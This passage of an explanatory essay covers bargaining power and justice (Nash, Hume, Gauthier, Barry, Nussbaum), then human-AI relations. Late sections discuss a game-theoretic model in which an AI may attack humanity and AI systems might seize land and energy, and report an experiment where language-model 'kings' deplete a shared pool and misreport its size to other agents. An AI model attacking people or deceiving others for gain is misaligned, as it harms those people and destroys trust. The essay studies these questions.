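The effects of unequal power also depend on whether people negotiate. Neuhofer (2016), in *Social Exchange Networks*, separates experiments on power and structure from those that emphasise reciprocity, emotions and cohesion. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* connects the two lines of research by comparing binding deals with reciprocal exchanges, in which people help each other without agreeing on terms. It predicted that people with more alternatives would use their power less in reciprocal exchange. A laboratory experiment supported the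 logic but only some of the predictions. A likely reason for the difference is that a negotiator can use power by refusing a poor offer, whereas someone in a reciprocal relationship has to withhold help and risk losing the help they get in return.

### Fixed alternatives, available deals and kept promises

All these models explain who gets more. They usually take as given what each party has without a deal and which deals are possible, and assume that the parties will keep the deal they make. A party that can change any of these three things has a kind of power that the division of 100 units does not show.

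Nash restricted his model to cases in which neither person can affect the other's welfare without consent. Coercion violates that condition. Suppose the party with an outside option of 40 can also threaten to lower the other's outside option from 0 to −20. The split then changes from 70/30 to 80/20. But the formula treats a threat to burn someone's barn the same as a drop in the wages she could earn in town. It also assumes that the threatening party would carry out the threat.

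A fuller model can let the parties choose what they do to each other while they disagree. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* adds this to alternating offers by having the parties play a separate game, which decides their payoffs, in every period without agreement. If the players are patient enough, the model can have many equilibria, including some in which fully rational and fully informed players go through long, wasteful delays before agreeing. Other versions still lead to a single, immediate agreement. Game theory can therefore represent bargaining under threat, but often without the single prediction that Rubinstein's model gives.

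The political scientist Stephen Krasner accepted the bargaining picture but argued in 1991 that scholars of international cooperation had focused on how states overcome obstacles to agreement and neglected the most important question, which is what agreement they reach. Several agreements are often efficient, meaning that no alternative would help one state without hurting another, and power determines which one the states adopt.

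Suppose two states must choose a common technical standard. Standard A would give them payoffs of 60 and 40, and standard B 40 and 70. If neither state would get anything without an agreement, Nash's rule selects B, because 40 × 70 is more than 60 × 40. If the first state could get 20 without an agreement, the rule subtracts 20 from its payoff under each standard. The products become 40 × 40 for A and 20 × 70 for B, so the rule selects A for both states.

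Krasner found support for his argument in global communications. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites), power was unequal, states disagreed on basic principles, and no international regime emerged. States did create regimes for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could settle the matter alone, and those rules changed as national power changed. Strong states accepted common rules where they needed others to take part, as an exchange model would predict.

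Payments between states can weaken Krasner's conclusion. In the example, standard B produces 110 in total and A produces 100. If the states can transfer money, Nash's rule selects B even when the first state has an outside option of 20, and the second state pays it 25. The first state ends up with 65 and the second with 45, so both do better than under A. The states then choose the more efficient standard, and their relative power determines who pays whom. However, governments cannot always make such payments, and a state may doubt that the payments will continue.

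*Ruling the World* (Gruber, 2000) describes a kind of power that Krasner's argument does not require. A group of states can go ahead with an arrangement that leaves outsiders worse off than before, and the outsiders then choose to join. Suppose three states each have 10. Two of them form a union that gives them 14 each and reduces the third to 5. If the third joins, it gets 7 and the founders get 15 each. It joins because 7 is more than 5, even though it ends up with less than the 10 it had before the union existed.

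In a bargaining model, the third state gains 2 if the model begins after the founders have acted, but loses 3 if it begins earlier. Like Moe's robber, the founders have removed the situation the other party preferred, though they have seized nothing and need not have threatened anyone. It is easy to add their earlier decision to the game, and they go ahead because 14 is more than 10. The fact that everyone chose to join an institution does not show that everyone gained from it.

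Gruber applied the argument to European monetary union and to Mexico's choice over the North American trade agreement. In a later chapter, *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (2004), he kept the assumption of rational choice and accepted that some institutions help self-interested states sustain cooperation. He argued that the states with the most influence over an institution's design are those least unhappy without one and those able to remove the status quo as an option. His main example of the second group is the architects of Europe's monetary regime. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praised Gruber for explaining why states join institutions that balance-of-power reasoning would lead them to oppose, but rejected his explanation of why institutions have multiplied.

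The last assumption is that the parties will keep their agreement. In 1998 the political scientist James Fearon examined it with a model in which states first negotiate a deal and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce it. A higher continuation probability makes the deal easier to enforce, as in the models of reciprocity, but it can also make the deal harder to reach. Suppose better terms are worth 5 more per round and a state loses 20 by holding out for them. With a continuation probability of 0.5, the deal lasts two rounds on average, so the better terms bring in only 10. With a probability of 0.9, it lasts ten rounds and they bring in 50. Both sides may then hold out and delay cooperation.

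Changes in power create a further difficulty, which Fearon described in a 1995 article on the causes of war. Suppose two villages dispute a spring worth 100 a year for the next two years. Either can fight for it at a cost of 10 to each side, and the winner keeps it for the rest of the two years. The upper village has an 80 per cent chance of winning this year but only a 20 per cent chance next year, because the lower village is growing. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10, or 150, to the upper village.

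If the villages keep the peace, the upper village can get at most 100 this year. Next year the lower village could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10, or 70, from fighting, so it will accept no less, which leaves the upper village at most 30. Peace is therefore worth at most 130 to the upper village, and it attacks because it can expect 150 from war now. Both villages would be better off if the upper village took all the water this year and the lower village took only 45 next year. The upper village would then get 155, and the lower village would get 45 instead of the 30 it can expect from war now.

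The lower village benefits from making this promise, but a year later it would benefit from breaking it. Choi expects similar behaviour in international institutions, where great powers that have grown stronger challenge rules written in an earlier era. Neither village lacks information, so a fair mediator who could only suggest terms would not help them. They would need someone able to impose a penalty of more than 25 on the lower village for breaking the promise, which is the difference between the 70 it could expect from fighting and the 45 it had agreed to accept.

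## What do exchange models say about those who have nothing to offer?

Each party in the bargaining models has something to withhold, such as labour, water or consent. Suppose instead that one party adds nothing to what the others can produce and can't hurt them either. An agreement with it creates no gain to divide, so under Nash's rule it gets only its outside option, and reciprocity gives nobody a reason to help it. Whether the strong will leave such a party out is a descriptive question, separate from the normative question of whether they would be wrong to do so. Philosophers who derive justice from mutual advantage have to answer both, because in their theories people owe each other only what they have reason to agree to.

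### Equality in Hobbes, inequality in Hume

Thomas Hobbes started from rough equality. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, he grants that some people are plainly stronger or quicker than others, but argues that the weakest can still kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thinks minds are even more equal than bodies, because prudence comes from experience, and equal time gives everyone equal experience. As further evidence, he observes that almost everyone is content with their own share of wisdom.

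At first, equality makes life worse. People of similar ability have similar hopes, so two people who want the same thing become enemies, and each has reason to strike first. Without a common power to frighten them all, they live in a war of every man against every man, in which nobody farms because somebody else may take the harvest. But equality also gives everyone a reason to want peace. People seek an agreement because they fear death and want a comfortable life, and even the strongest person has this fear because the others can kill him.

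This argument depends on people being equally vulnerable to one another. It gives them a reason to show restraint toward a person with no land, tools or skills, provided she could be dangerous. But it gives no such reason to someone whom nobody can harm. Hobbes even calls it reasonable for a fearful person to master as many others as he can, until no remaining power could endanger him. Anyone who succeeded would not need an agreement to be safe.

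David Hume considered that possibility a century later in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He argues that justice, by which he mainly means respect for property, exists only because it is useful to society. He tests the claim by imagining conditions in which justice would have no use. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would divide goods into mine and yours. If everyone cared as much about others as about themselves, nobody would need promises. After a shipwreck, survivors may seize whatever will save them, regardless of who owned it.

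Hume imagines a species that lives among humans and can reason, but is too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thinks "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat these creatures gently, but only our compassion would restrain us. Strictly speaking, we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing that we wanted to take. He would not call our dealings with them society, which "supposes a degree of equality".

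Hume says that animals are plainly in this position. He is more critical when he turns to people, writing that Europeans' superiority over the peoples of the Americas "tempted us to imagine" that those peoples were in the same position, and that Europeans abandoned both justice and humanity towards them. He adds that men in many countries have reduced women to something like slavery, and are strong enough to keep them there as long as the men stay united. But he says women commonly break up that alliance through charm and persuasion. Even a large advantage in strength can therefore depend on the strong continuing to cooperate.

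In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, the political philosopher Brian Barry (1989) says that Hume's account in the passage has impressive power to explain when moral constraints will actually work. It would explain why victors in war killed and enslaved the defeated, why European settlers nearly exterminated native peoples in North America and Australia, and why humans treat animals as they do. However, Barry does not accept it as a theory of what justice requires.

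Slavery only partly fits this explanation. Enslaved people had a great deal to offer, which is why others enslaved them, but they could not refuse to provide it. Exchange therefore fails to protect people whose help can be taken by force, as well as people whose help nobody wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes arguments by Carole Pateman and Charles Mills that men and white people have maintained agreements among themselves, often implicit, to dominate everyone else. The entry says that these agreements would be irrational under a theory of mutual advantage, since the people they exclude could also contribute. But that follows only if the dominant group would gain more from cooperation than from coercion.

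### Gauthier's bargain and its starting point

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) argues that self-interested people have reason to be moral even when they could gain by cheating. He offers this as a way out of the prisoner's dilemma. People who are disposed to keep agreements with others like themselves can win each other's trust, and so gain from cooperation that known cheats miss. In his account, the rules of morality are those that rational people would accept in an imagined bargain where each knew their own talents and possessions.

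Gauthier's bargaining rule compares how much each party gives up. A party's relative concession is

(best possible payoff − actual payoff) / (best possible payoff − starting payoff)

where the best possible payoff is what the party would get if it received the whole gain from cooperating. The rule selects the agreement whose largest relative concession is as small as possible. When the parties are dividing something like grain, and value each sack equally, they split the gain in half, as they would under Nash's rule.

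Suppose two neighbours can each grow ten sacks alone. The stronger hires guards for two sacks and takes seven from the weaker, which leaves him with 15 and her with 3. If they worked together on an irrigation channel, they could grow eight more sacks in total, and if he also dismissed the guards, they would save another two. Gauthier's rule gives different results depending on whether the bargain starts before or after the robbery:

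| Situation | Stronger neighbour | Weaker neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Each farms alone | 10 | 10 |
| The stronger robs the weaker | 15 | 3 |
| Bargain that starts from the robbery | 20 | 8 |
| Bargain that starts from farming alone | 14 | 14 |

If the bargain starts from the outcome of the robbery, the weaker neighbour gains from the bargain but still ends up with less than if she had never had a neighbour. The economist James Buchanan started from the outcome of such uncooperative behaviour, and John Harsanyi started from what the parties could threaten to do to each other. Gauthier rejects both starting points and adds a condition he calls the proviso, adapted from John Locke by way of Robert Nozick. It forbids people to better their own situation through dealings that worsen someone else's. Lehning (1990) explains in *Right constraints?* that Gauthier judges whether I have made you worse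 off by comparing your situation with what you could have expected in my absence. The neighbours must therefore start from ten sacks each.

Gauthier gives a practical reason for the proviso. A robbery victim who is offered a deal may have to accept it, but Gauthier writes that "I will not voluntarily comply" (quoted in the blog post *24. Morals by Agreement*, 2009). In the example, the weaker neighbour would have no reason to keep handing over sacks after the guards had gone. A robber who wants willing cooperation must therefore offer terms that don't depend on the robbery.

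But the stronger neighbour may not need willing cooperation. Robbery gives him 15 sacks and the deal under the proviso gives him 14, so he does better by continuing to rob her, even if she refuses every other deal. If the guards use up four sacks instead of two, robbery leaves him with 13, and he does better by accepting the deal. Self-interest therefore gives him a reason to follow the proviso only if she can make robbery less rewarding than the deal. Gauthier's practical reason for the proviso best protects people who already have some power to resist.

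Gauthier also argues that someone who did not know which person in society she was would choose the proviso. Lehning finds that both arguments assume what they are meant to prove. In Gauthier's theory, people bring rights to the bargain instead of obtaining them through it, and Lehning thinks the theory would be stronger if they first had to agree on those rights. He also objects that Gauthier lets people bring unequal physical and mental abilities to the bargain but treats them all as equally skilled bargainers. Lehning considers the assumption of equal skill an ad hoc way to make the procedure look equal.

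The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general difficulty with the starting point of the agreement. If it already includes moral rules, it is unclear what the agreement adds, but if it includes none, the result may reward people according to what they can threaten, which John Rawls refused to call justice. Gauthier later gave up the bargaining model. In a 2013 article, he described rational people as cooperators who leave no possible gains unused and who choose the outcome that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. That principle still divides only the benefits of cooperation, so it offers little to a person with whom cooperation produces no benefits.

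The proviso doesn't help such a person much either, because it forbids making others worse off without requiring anyone to make them better off. Someone who could not survive alone would have nothing without other people, so by this test others do not wrong her by giving her nothing. In a passage Lehning quotes, Gauthier also narrows the people one may not take advantage of from "any other persons" to "any other co-operator".

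### Barry, Nussbaum and the replies

Barry's *Theories of Justice* distinguishes two accounts of justice. Justice as mutual advantage consists of limits on self-interest that benefit everyone who accepts them. Justice as impartiality consists of principles that people could accept from a standpoint that doesn't favour their own position. The stronger neighbour's 20 sacks could be just under the first account if robbery counts as the starting point, but would be unjust under the second.

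Barry objects to mutual advantage partly because unequal outside options shape the supposedly just result. Il Sole 24 Ore's *mind the Economy/ Justice 127* quotes his conclusion that such justice is "necessarily corrupted by the asymmetry of positions". His alternative, set out in *Justice as Impartiality*, borrows a test from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. The test is whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle as a basis for informed and unforced agreement, as Times Higher Education's *Liberty, neutrality, equity* (1997) explains. On this view, concern for others does not depend on needing anything from them.

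Barry makes the same objection about animals. People can train a dog to obey rules and benefit from its obedience, but he does not think this makes the dog a partner in a moral agreement. A theory of mutual advantage therefore cannot give humans a direct duty not to make animals suffer, but an impartial theory could. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing who they would be, and Barry sees no reason in principle why the choosers could not represent every creature capable of feeling. However, he finds it hard to imagine choosing rules without knowing whether one will be a human or a flea. He also doubts that the exercise adds much, because if bears suffer when people set dogs on them for sport, that is already a reason to stop.

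Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), objects that social contract theories treat the people who choose the principles of justice and those whom the principles protect as the same group. A person with a severe cognitive disability may be unable to negotiate or to repay what her care costs, and an animal can't negotiate at all, but Nussbaum argues that both can be owed justice. She proposes judging a society by whether each individual has a real opportunity to live with dignity, whatever that individual contributes. For animals, the standard depends on the kind of life their species leads.

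Defenders of mutual advantage have tried to include more people without giving up the basic idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2005 reply by Lawrence Becker, who argued that many disabled people already contribute and that many others could with rehabilitation or changes to their surroundings, so everyone gains from including them. For people who can't contribute even with help, Becker proposed an insurance scheme that would guarantee a dignified standard of care to anyone who needed it.

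The first part of this reply is persuasive because it corrects a false belief about who has something to offer. The insurance scheme is harder to justify by self-interest. Suppose care costs 100 units, five people in a group of 100 already need it, and each of the others has a 1 per cent chance of needing it. If everyone paid the same premium, it would be about 6 units. A healthy person could insure herself for about 1 unit by joining a scheme that excluded the five. She would choose the equal premium if she didn't know whether she was one of the five, but in Gauthier's bargain people do know.

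Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argued that a cooperative society also depends on trust, which reduces the resources needed for enforcement, and that people who depend on others for care can help build it by trusting their carers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this reply assumes that people who become used to cooperating lose the inclination to cheat, an assumption critics often question. Some people with the most severe disabilities may also be unable to contribute trust in this way.

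Another reply relies on people who care about the weak. Andrew Cohen argued that contractors can give animals moral standing through agreements with each other. If Bob refuses to cooperate with Jane unless she recognises duties to his dog, Jane has a reason to accept them. This is a realistic way for the powerless to gain protection, but the dog's standing depends on Bob's affection and on how much Jane values his cooperation, so a pig with nobody to bargain for it gets nothing. Barry similarly pointed out that human sympathy varies between times and places and goes mostly to pets.

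Theories of mutual advantage require everyone to gain from an arrangement, so nobody has to sacrifice themselves for it, a strength that these objections can hide. Jean Hampton and other feminist philosophers used this requirement to criticise relationships that exploit one person's affection and willingness to care for others, even when an appeal to love or duty might have excused them.

Impartial theories have their own difficulty, because someone who does not care about impartiality may ask why their principles should guide her. *Justice as Impartiality* claimed to make a universally valid case for liberal egalitarian principles, and *The Good, the Bad, and the Impartial* (2009) argues that it failed. Gauthier was trying to give even an indifferent person a reason. But people may owe the weak protection even if no selfish reason for it can be found. Barry and Nussbaum answer the normative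 question better than Gauthier does, while Hume's warning about the effects of unchecked power remains relevant to the descriptive one.

### When humans are the weaker side

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the descriptive argument to a future in which AI replaces most human labour. They argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work and thought. They point out that wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of US national output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. If AI did the work, income would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, who would then have less influence as consumers too.

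Workers lose leverage when their government no longer depends on taxing their wages. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike threatens most of its income, so it has reason to make large concessions. If AI companies supply 95% of revenue and wages only 5%, the same strike threatens very little. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded in this way to have little incentive to represent its citizens. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, because companies and governments that keep humans in charge may lose out to competitors that don't.

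People could still own the companies, or receive a share of the profits through taxes and public payments. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might raise living standards for a time, even as human influence declined. In the more extreme outcome they describe, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues show how people could lose one important source of influence, but not that all the others would fail. Pensioners and children in many countries already receive support without doing paid work, because of laws, family ties and moral beliefs. However, these protections developed in societies that depended on human workers, so they are weak evidence about one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues stress that even the worst governments of the past relied on human labour, which means there is no direct historical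 test of their prediction.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein consider an earlier stage, when humans and AI systems could still harm each other. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that humans should give capable AI systems legal rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts, so that both sides can gain from trade. Their argument rests on human safety, so it does not require AI systems to be conscious. Exchange could therefore justify rights for a machine that feels nothing, but not for an animal that suffers and has nothing to trade.

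A draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *From Conflict to Coexistence*, sets out their model and adds two versions in which humans and AI depend on each other. Humanity and a single AI with different goals each decide once, at the same time, whether to attack or leave the other alone. The numbers are illustrative, with humanity's payoff first:

| Version | Neither attacks | Only humans attack | Only the AI attacks | Both attack |
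|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dependence (Salib and Goldstein) | 3,000 / 3,000 | 5,000 / 0 | 0 / 5,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Moderate dependence | 3,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 0 | 0 / 4,000 | 500 / 500 |
| Deep dependence | 4,000 / 4,000 | 2,000 / 0 | 0 / 3,000 | 500 / 500 |

Salib and Goldstein's version is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Repeating the game can't easily solve this, because a successful attack leaves the victim unable to respond. Under moderate dependence, humans would rather leave a peaceful AI alone, since they would lose its services if they shut it down. But the AI still gains by attacking peaceful humans, so humans who expect this will also attack. Humans' dependence on the AI therefore does not protect them.

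Under deep dependence, the AI needs human labour and infrastructure, so it also prefers peace if it expects humans to hold back. Peace and mutual attack are then both equilibria. With these payoffs, the AI does at least as well by holding back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that humans will do the same. For humans, the threshold is one in five. Legal rights might help by making trade more valuable and giving each side more reason to expect the other to hold back.

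*From Conflict to Coexistence* criticises the original model for treating humanity as a single player, when the actual parties would be companies, governments and other institutions with different interests. It also predicts that the first such AI will appear in an economy that already relies on AI systems. A more basic limit is the assumption that the AI is only moderately powerful, so humans have some chance of attacking it successfully or defending themselves. Against a much stronger AI, humans could be in the position of Hume's powerless creatures.

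The AI's need for human labour may also disappear, as Kulveit and colleagues predict. Economists might reply that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at every task, because the more capable party benefits by concentrating on what it does best. But that argument only shows that trade is better than no trade, assuming each side keeps what it owns. A powerful AI could instead take the land and energy that humans use, and the gains from trade might be too small to dissuade it.

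## What happens when one participant can take whatever is left?

A party that can seize what others produce doesn't need to offer them a deal. The others may then stop producing or saving anything, because they expect to lose it. *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) tested this with groups of four people. In some groups, one member could take everything the others had left in a shared pool.

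### Four people and 120 dollars

The pool starts with $120. Each person can take up to $30 from it, in steps of $3, but receives only a third of what she takes. The four then divide whatever remains in the pool equally. If zᵢ is the amount that person i takes, her payoff is

payoffᵢ = zᵢ/3 + (120 − z₁ − z₂ − z₃ − z₄)/4

The game is a social dilemma. Taking $3 gives a person $1 and lowers her share of the pool by 75 cents, so she gains 25 cents, but the other three lose 75 cents each. Each person earns $30 if nobody takes anything and $10 if all four take $30 each.

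Cox and colleagues compared three versions. With equal power, all four people choose at the same time. In the boss version, three "workers" choose first, and the boss sees their choices before taking up to $30. In the king version, three "peasants" choose first, and the king can then take any amount of what remains. Each group played only once, so nobody could reward or punish anyone afterwards.

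Purely selfish players would empty the pool in every version. A selfish king gains 25 cents from each $3 he takes, so he takes everything. Peasants who expect this get nothing from money they leave behind, so they take $30 each, the king gets the last $30, and everyone earns $10. With equal power or with a boss, each player also gains 25 cents from every $3 taken, so all four again take $30 and earn $10. The king therefore gains nothing from his extra power when all the players are selfish and expect the others to be. Any difference between the versions must come from people who trust others enough to leave money in the pool, or who hold back when they could take it.

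However, people can lose more by trusting others when there is a king. Leaving $3 in the pool costs a person 25 cents if the money stays there, but a full dollar if the king takes it.

Cox and colleagues also ran versions of all three games in which each person started with $10 of her own. Every dollar she contributed became $3 in a common fund. Keeping all $10 has the same effect on everyone's payoff as taking $30 from the pool, so both designs offer the same final outcomes. A king in this design could add his own money to the fund or take out what the others had put in.

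### Restraint by people

The participants were 280 undergraduates at Georgia State University and Indiana University, divided anonymously into 70 groups:

| Version | Groups starting with a common pool | Groups starting with private money |
|---|---|---|
| Equal power | 9 | 8 |
| Boss | 8 | 7 |
| King | 19 | 19 |

Groups with equal power earned well above $40, the total selfish players would have earned. In the common-pool design, a boss had no detectable effect on how much was left at the end, but a king reduced it sharply. In the private-money design, a boss reduced the fund somewhat, though this result was borderline statistically significant. A king clearly reduced it.

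Peasants in both designs left or contributed less than people with equal power did, so some of the loss occurred before the king made his choice. Cox and colleagues report average choices for three of the versions, and the payoff formula gives the corresponding earnings:

| Version | Each of the first three leaves or adds | Last person | Group earns | Each of the first three earns | Last person earns |
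|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss, private money | $16.44 | adds $10.62 | $80 | $19.50 | $21.45 |
| King, private money | $15.84 | removes $0.63 | $71 | $16.45 | $21.95 |
| King, common pool | $13.41 | removes $18.16 | $55 | $11.05 | $21.55 |

The second and third columns compare each choice with taking $30 from the pool, or with keeping all of one's private money. A peasant in the last row could have taken $30 but left $13.41 of it in the pool. The king in that row took $18.16 more than $30, about $48 in all.

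The last person earned nearly the same amount in all three rows, so the kings gained almost nothing from their extra power. But that power reduced what the other three earned. Peasants who shared a common pool with a king earned only about a dollar more than the $10 each could have guaranteed by taking the full $30.

Kings took far more from a common pool than from a fund of private contributions, even though the peasants' choices in the two designs did not differ significantly. A model in which people care only about the final payoffs, including how fair they are, can't explain this. Cox and colleagues explain it with a theory of reciprocity in which people judge an action by comparing it with the starting point. A king can therefore see the same sum as a gift from the peasants if the money started in private hands, but as what they left after taking some for themselves if it started in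 the pool.

The evidence for this explanation is moderate. After noticing the difference between the two kinds of king, Cox and colleagues doubled the number of king groups to check that it wasn't due to the small sample. The difference persisted, although adding participants after looking at the results makes the usual significance tests too lenient. The theory also implies that kings should treat generous peasants better. Cox and colleagues consider their data weakly consistent with that prediction, but in their regression the amount the first three people left in the pool had no significant effect on what the last person did.

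### Twelve rounds with language models

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted the common-pool design to language-model agents. His simulation, SovSim, places four agents in a game of up to 12 rounds, usually with the same model in all four roles. Each agent receives the rules, the size of the pool and a history of earlier rounds. After each round, the money left in the pool doubles, up to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool counts as depleted and the game ends. The 12 rounds and the regrowth follow GovSim, an earlier simulation in which all agents have equal rights.

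Regrowth gives even a selfish king a reason to hold back. The group can take $60 from a full pool in each round, because the other $60 doubles and fills it again. If the peasants take $12 each, they leave $84. A king who takes $24 of that earns $8 directly and $15 as his share of the rest, or $23 for the round. A king who takes all $84 earns $28, but nothing in any later round. He gains $5 now and gives up about $23 in each remaining round. The last round is the only one in which he loses nothing by emptying the pool. Cox and colleagues' kings played only one round, so they had no such reason for restraint.

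Borah tested eleven models and ran each version five times per model. He also added a version in which only the king sees the true size of the pool and tells the peasants a figure that may be false. The fall in survival in the table is how much less often a model lasted all 12 rounds than it did with equal power, averaged across models.

| Version | Runs that lasted 12 rounds, out of 55 | Average fall in survival |
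|---|---|---|
| Equal power | 52 | – |
| Boss | 36 | 34.5% |
| King | 15 | 72.7% |
| King who can misreport the pool | 7 | 87.3% |

A version of *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning covers six models and gives the largest fall in survival as 86.7 per cent. A boss reduced survival by 53.3 per cent for the six models in Borah's main results, but by only 12 per cent for the five he added. A king did similar damage in both sets. Seven of the eleven models lost the pool in every run with a king, and only GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash kept it in all five runs.

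### Why GPT-4o's pool survived a king and GPT-5's did not

In two models from OpenAI, the outcome depends on both the king and the peasants. With GPT-4o, peasants typically took moderate amounts of about $12 each. The king took little for eleven rounds and then about $75 in the last. In one run he took nothing at first, saying that this would encourage the peasants to conserve the pool. In the final round he said that conservation no longer mattered. A selfish but far-sighted king would behave in roughly this way, so his long restraint is not good evidence that he cared about the peasants.

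With GPT-5, the pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average and never reached the twelfth round. In the first round, the peasants took about $16 each and the king took about $26. Together they took about $73, when the pool could replace only $60. As the pool shrank, so did the amount they could safely take, but they kept taking too much. One GPT-5 peasant reasoned that the king might empty the pool anyway, so taking the full $30 gave the best guaranteed payoff.

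GPT-5's king took a somewhat larger share of what the peasants left behind than GPT-4o's did, averaging 37.5 per cent compared with 29.7 per cent. The difference mattered because GPT-5's peasants left less behind, so the group was less able to withstand a king who took a large share.

GPT-5 did much better with a boss. All five runs lasted the full 12 rounds, even though the boss took about $30 nearly every time. The workers took only about $9 each, which kept the total to $57 and let the pool refill. At those amounts, the boss earns $25.75 a round and each worker earns $18.75, which is $1.25 less than everyone would earn by taking equal shares of $15.

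Workers can protect the pool because they know the most the boss can take. One worker, played by OpenAI's o3, made this calculation and chose $9. Peasants can't protect the pool this way, because however little they take, a king can take whatever is left.

Across the six main models, the pool survived for an average of 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king. Borah matched the runs in 30 pairs, and the pool lasted longer with a boss in 22 of them and longer with a king in one. He compares the boss's limit to graduated sanctions, which are penalties that grow with the seriousness of a breach. The comparison is loose, because the software prevents a boss from taking more than $30, so nobody has to catch or punish her. SovSim therefore supports limiting a powerful party, but it can't show whether a group would manage to enforce the limit. Experiments on punishment come closer to testing that.

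Across all eleven models, the pool ran out sooner where the king took a larger share of what the peasants had left. The correlation was −0.86, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Part of this relationship is built into the game, since a king who takes everything ends it at once. The peasants also affect the king's share. A king who takes $15 takes half of what is left if they leave $30, but a fifth if they leave $75.

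Borah's reading of the agents' written reasoning suggests three different causes of collapse:

- GPT-4o-mini's kings considered only the current round. One of them took $72 of the $78 that the peasants had left and earned $25.50. Taking $18 would have earned $21 and refilled the pool.
- Peasants played by o3, o4-mini and often GPT-5 expected the king to take everything, so they took as much as they could. This is the selfish prediction for the one-round game. If all three peasants take $30 from a full pool, even a king who takes nothing can't stop it from shrinking to $60.
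- Llama 3.3 70B's agents tried to be moderate but didn't adjust as the pool shrank. In one run, the peasants took $15 each and the king $60, which left $15 to grow into $30. The peasants then took $9 each, leaving $3.

Poor arithmetic explains little of this. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions, yet its pool collapsed in the first round of every run with a king. The words "king" and "peasant" don't explain it either, at least for the two models Borah tested. When he replaced them with neutral labels, GPT-4o-mini still lost the pool in all five runs and GPT-4o still kept it in all five.

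### A king who controls the information

Among the six main models, kings who could announce the size of the pool gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most announced less than the true amount, which could lead peasants to take less and leave more for the king. In one run, GPT-4o's king announced $100 when the pool held $120, then took $60 of the $93 that the peasants left. GPT-4o-mini's kings instead overstated the size of the pool, which gives peasants a reason to take more.

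The instructions made false announcements more likely, because they told the king that the figure need not be true and warned the peasants that it might not be. The high rate of misreporting shows that these models readily used an option the rules gave them, which is weaker evidence of dishonesty than if they had lied when the rules forbade it.

The fall in survival from 15 runs to 7 is also less decisive than it looks. In the six main models, the pool lasted an average of 3.8 rounds with misreporting and 4.5 without, which was not a significant difference. But misreporting did significantly increase the king's share and make payoffs less equal. Once a king can take everything, control over information seems mainly to affect who gets the money before the pool collapses. GPT-4o was a partial exception: two of its five runs failed when the king could misreport, and none failed otherwise.

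### People once, machines repeatedly

Human kings took about $48 on average, so Llama 3.3 70B's kings, who took $60, were the closest to them. Borah gives the human average as $18.16 and describes GPT-4o's kings, who took $17.40 in the first round, as the closest, but Cox and colleagues counted only the amount a king took beyond $30. The kings of GPT-4o, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini were all much more restrained than the human kings. GPT-4o-mini's kings took $72.60, which is about one and a half times the human amount, not four times as Borah's comparison suggests.

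Even the corrected figures compare two different situations. A person playing the king had no future rounds to protect, while a language model in the first of 12 rounds had 11 more to protect. The human experiment measures how much people hold back when doing so brings no later benefit. SovSim also tests whether an agent can plan ahead and whether it expects others to do so. A king made cooperation worse in both experiments, but collapse in SovSim often results from poor planning as well as a lack of generosity.

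Borah also ran each version only five times, and set the models to choose their most likely output each time. Several models produced identical results in all five runs, so the repetitions add little information about them. In a check with more random output, GPT-4o's pool survived a king in only four of five runs. Most of the models were older or smaller, such as GPT-4o from 2024 and o3 from 2025, so the failure rates may not apply to newer systems. Release date was a poor guide to performance within the set. Mistral Large 3 is newer than GPT-4o but lost the pool in the first round of every run with a king.

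Borah also left out most of what people use to restrain the powerful. His agents could not talk to each other, form an alliance or impose penalties. The peasants could not replace the king, as agents might in a simulation with elected leaders. They could respond to the king only by taking more or taking less. The results are therefore evidence about unchecked power, and they do not show that groups of language models are unable to govern themselves when power is unequal.

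### Rank without greater strength

One agent can also come to dominate another when the rules give neither an advantage. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues studied this with a game called Chicken Coop in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). Their agents used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually learns to repeat those that bring higher rewards. The agents had no language and no instructions about rank.

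Six agents meet in random pairs, and each either fights as a hawk or yields as a dove. This is the setup in Foley and colleagues' model of bullies, except that no agent has an advantage in a fight. Suppose a hawk gets 3 against a dove, who gets 1, while two doves get 2 each and two hawks get −4 each. Two agents who each play hawk half the time then average 0.5. If one always plays hawk and the other always yields, they get 3 and 1. Neither gains by changing alone, because the first would fall from 3 to 2 and the second from 1 to −4. The reverse arrangement is an equally stable equilibrium, so the two agents have to settle on one of them.

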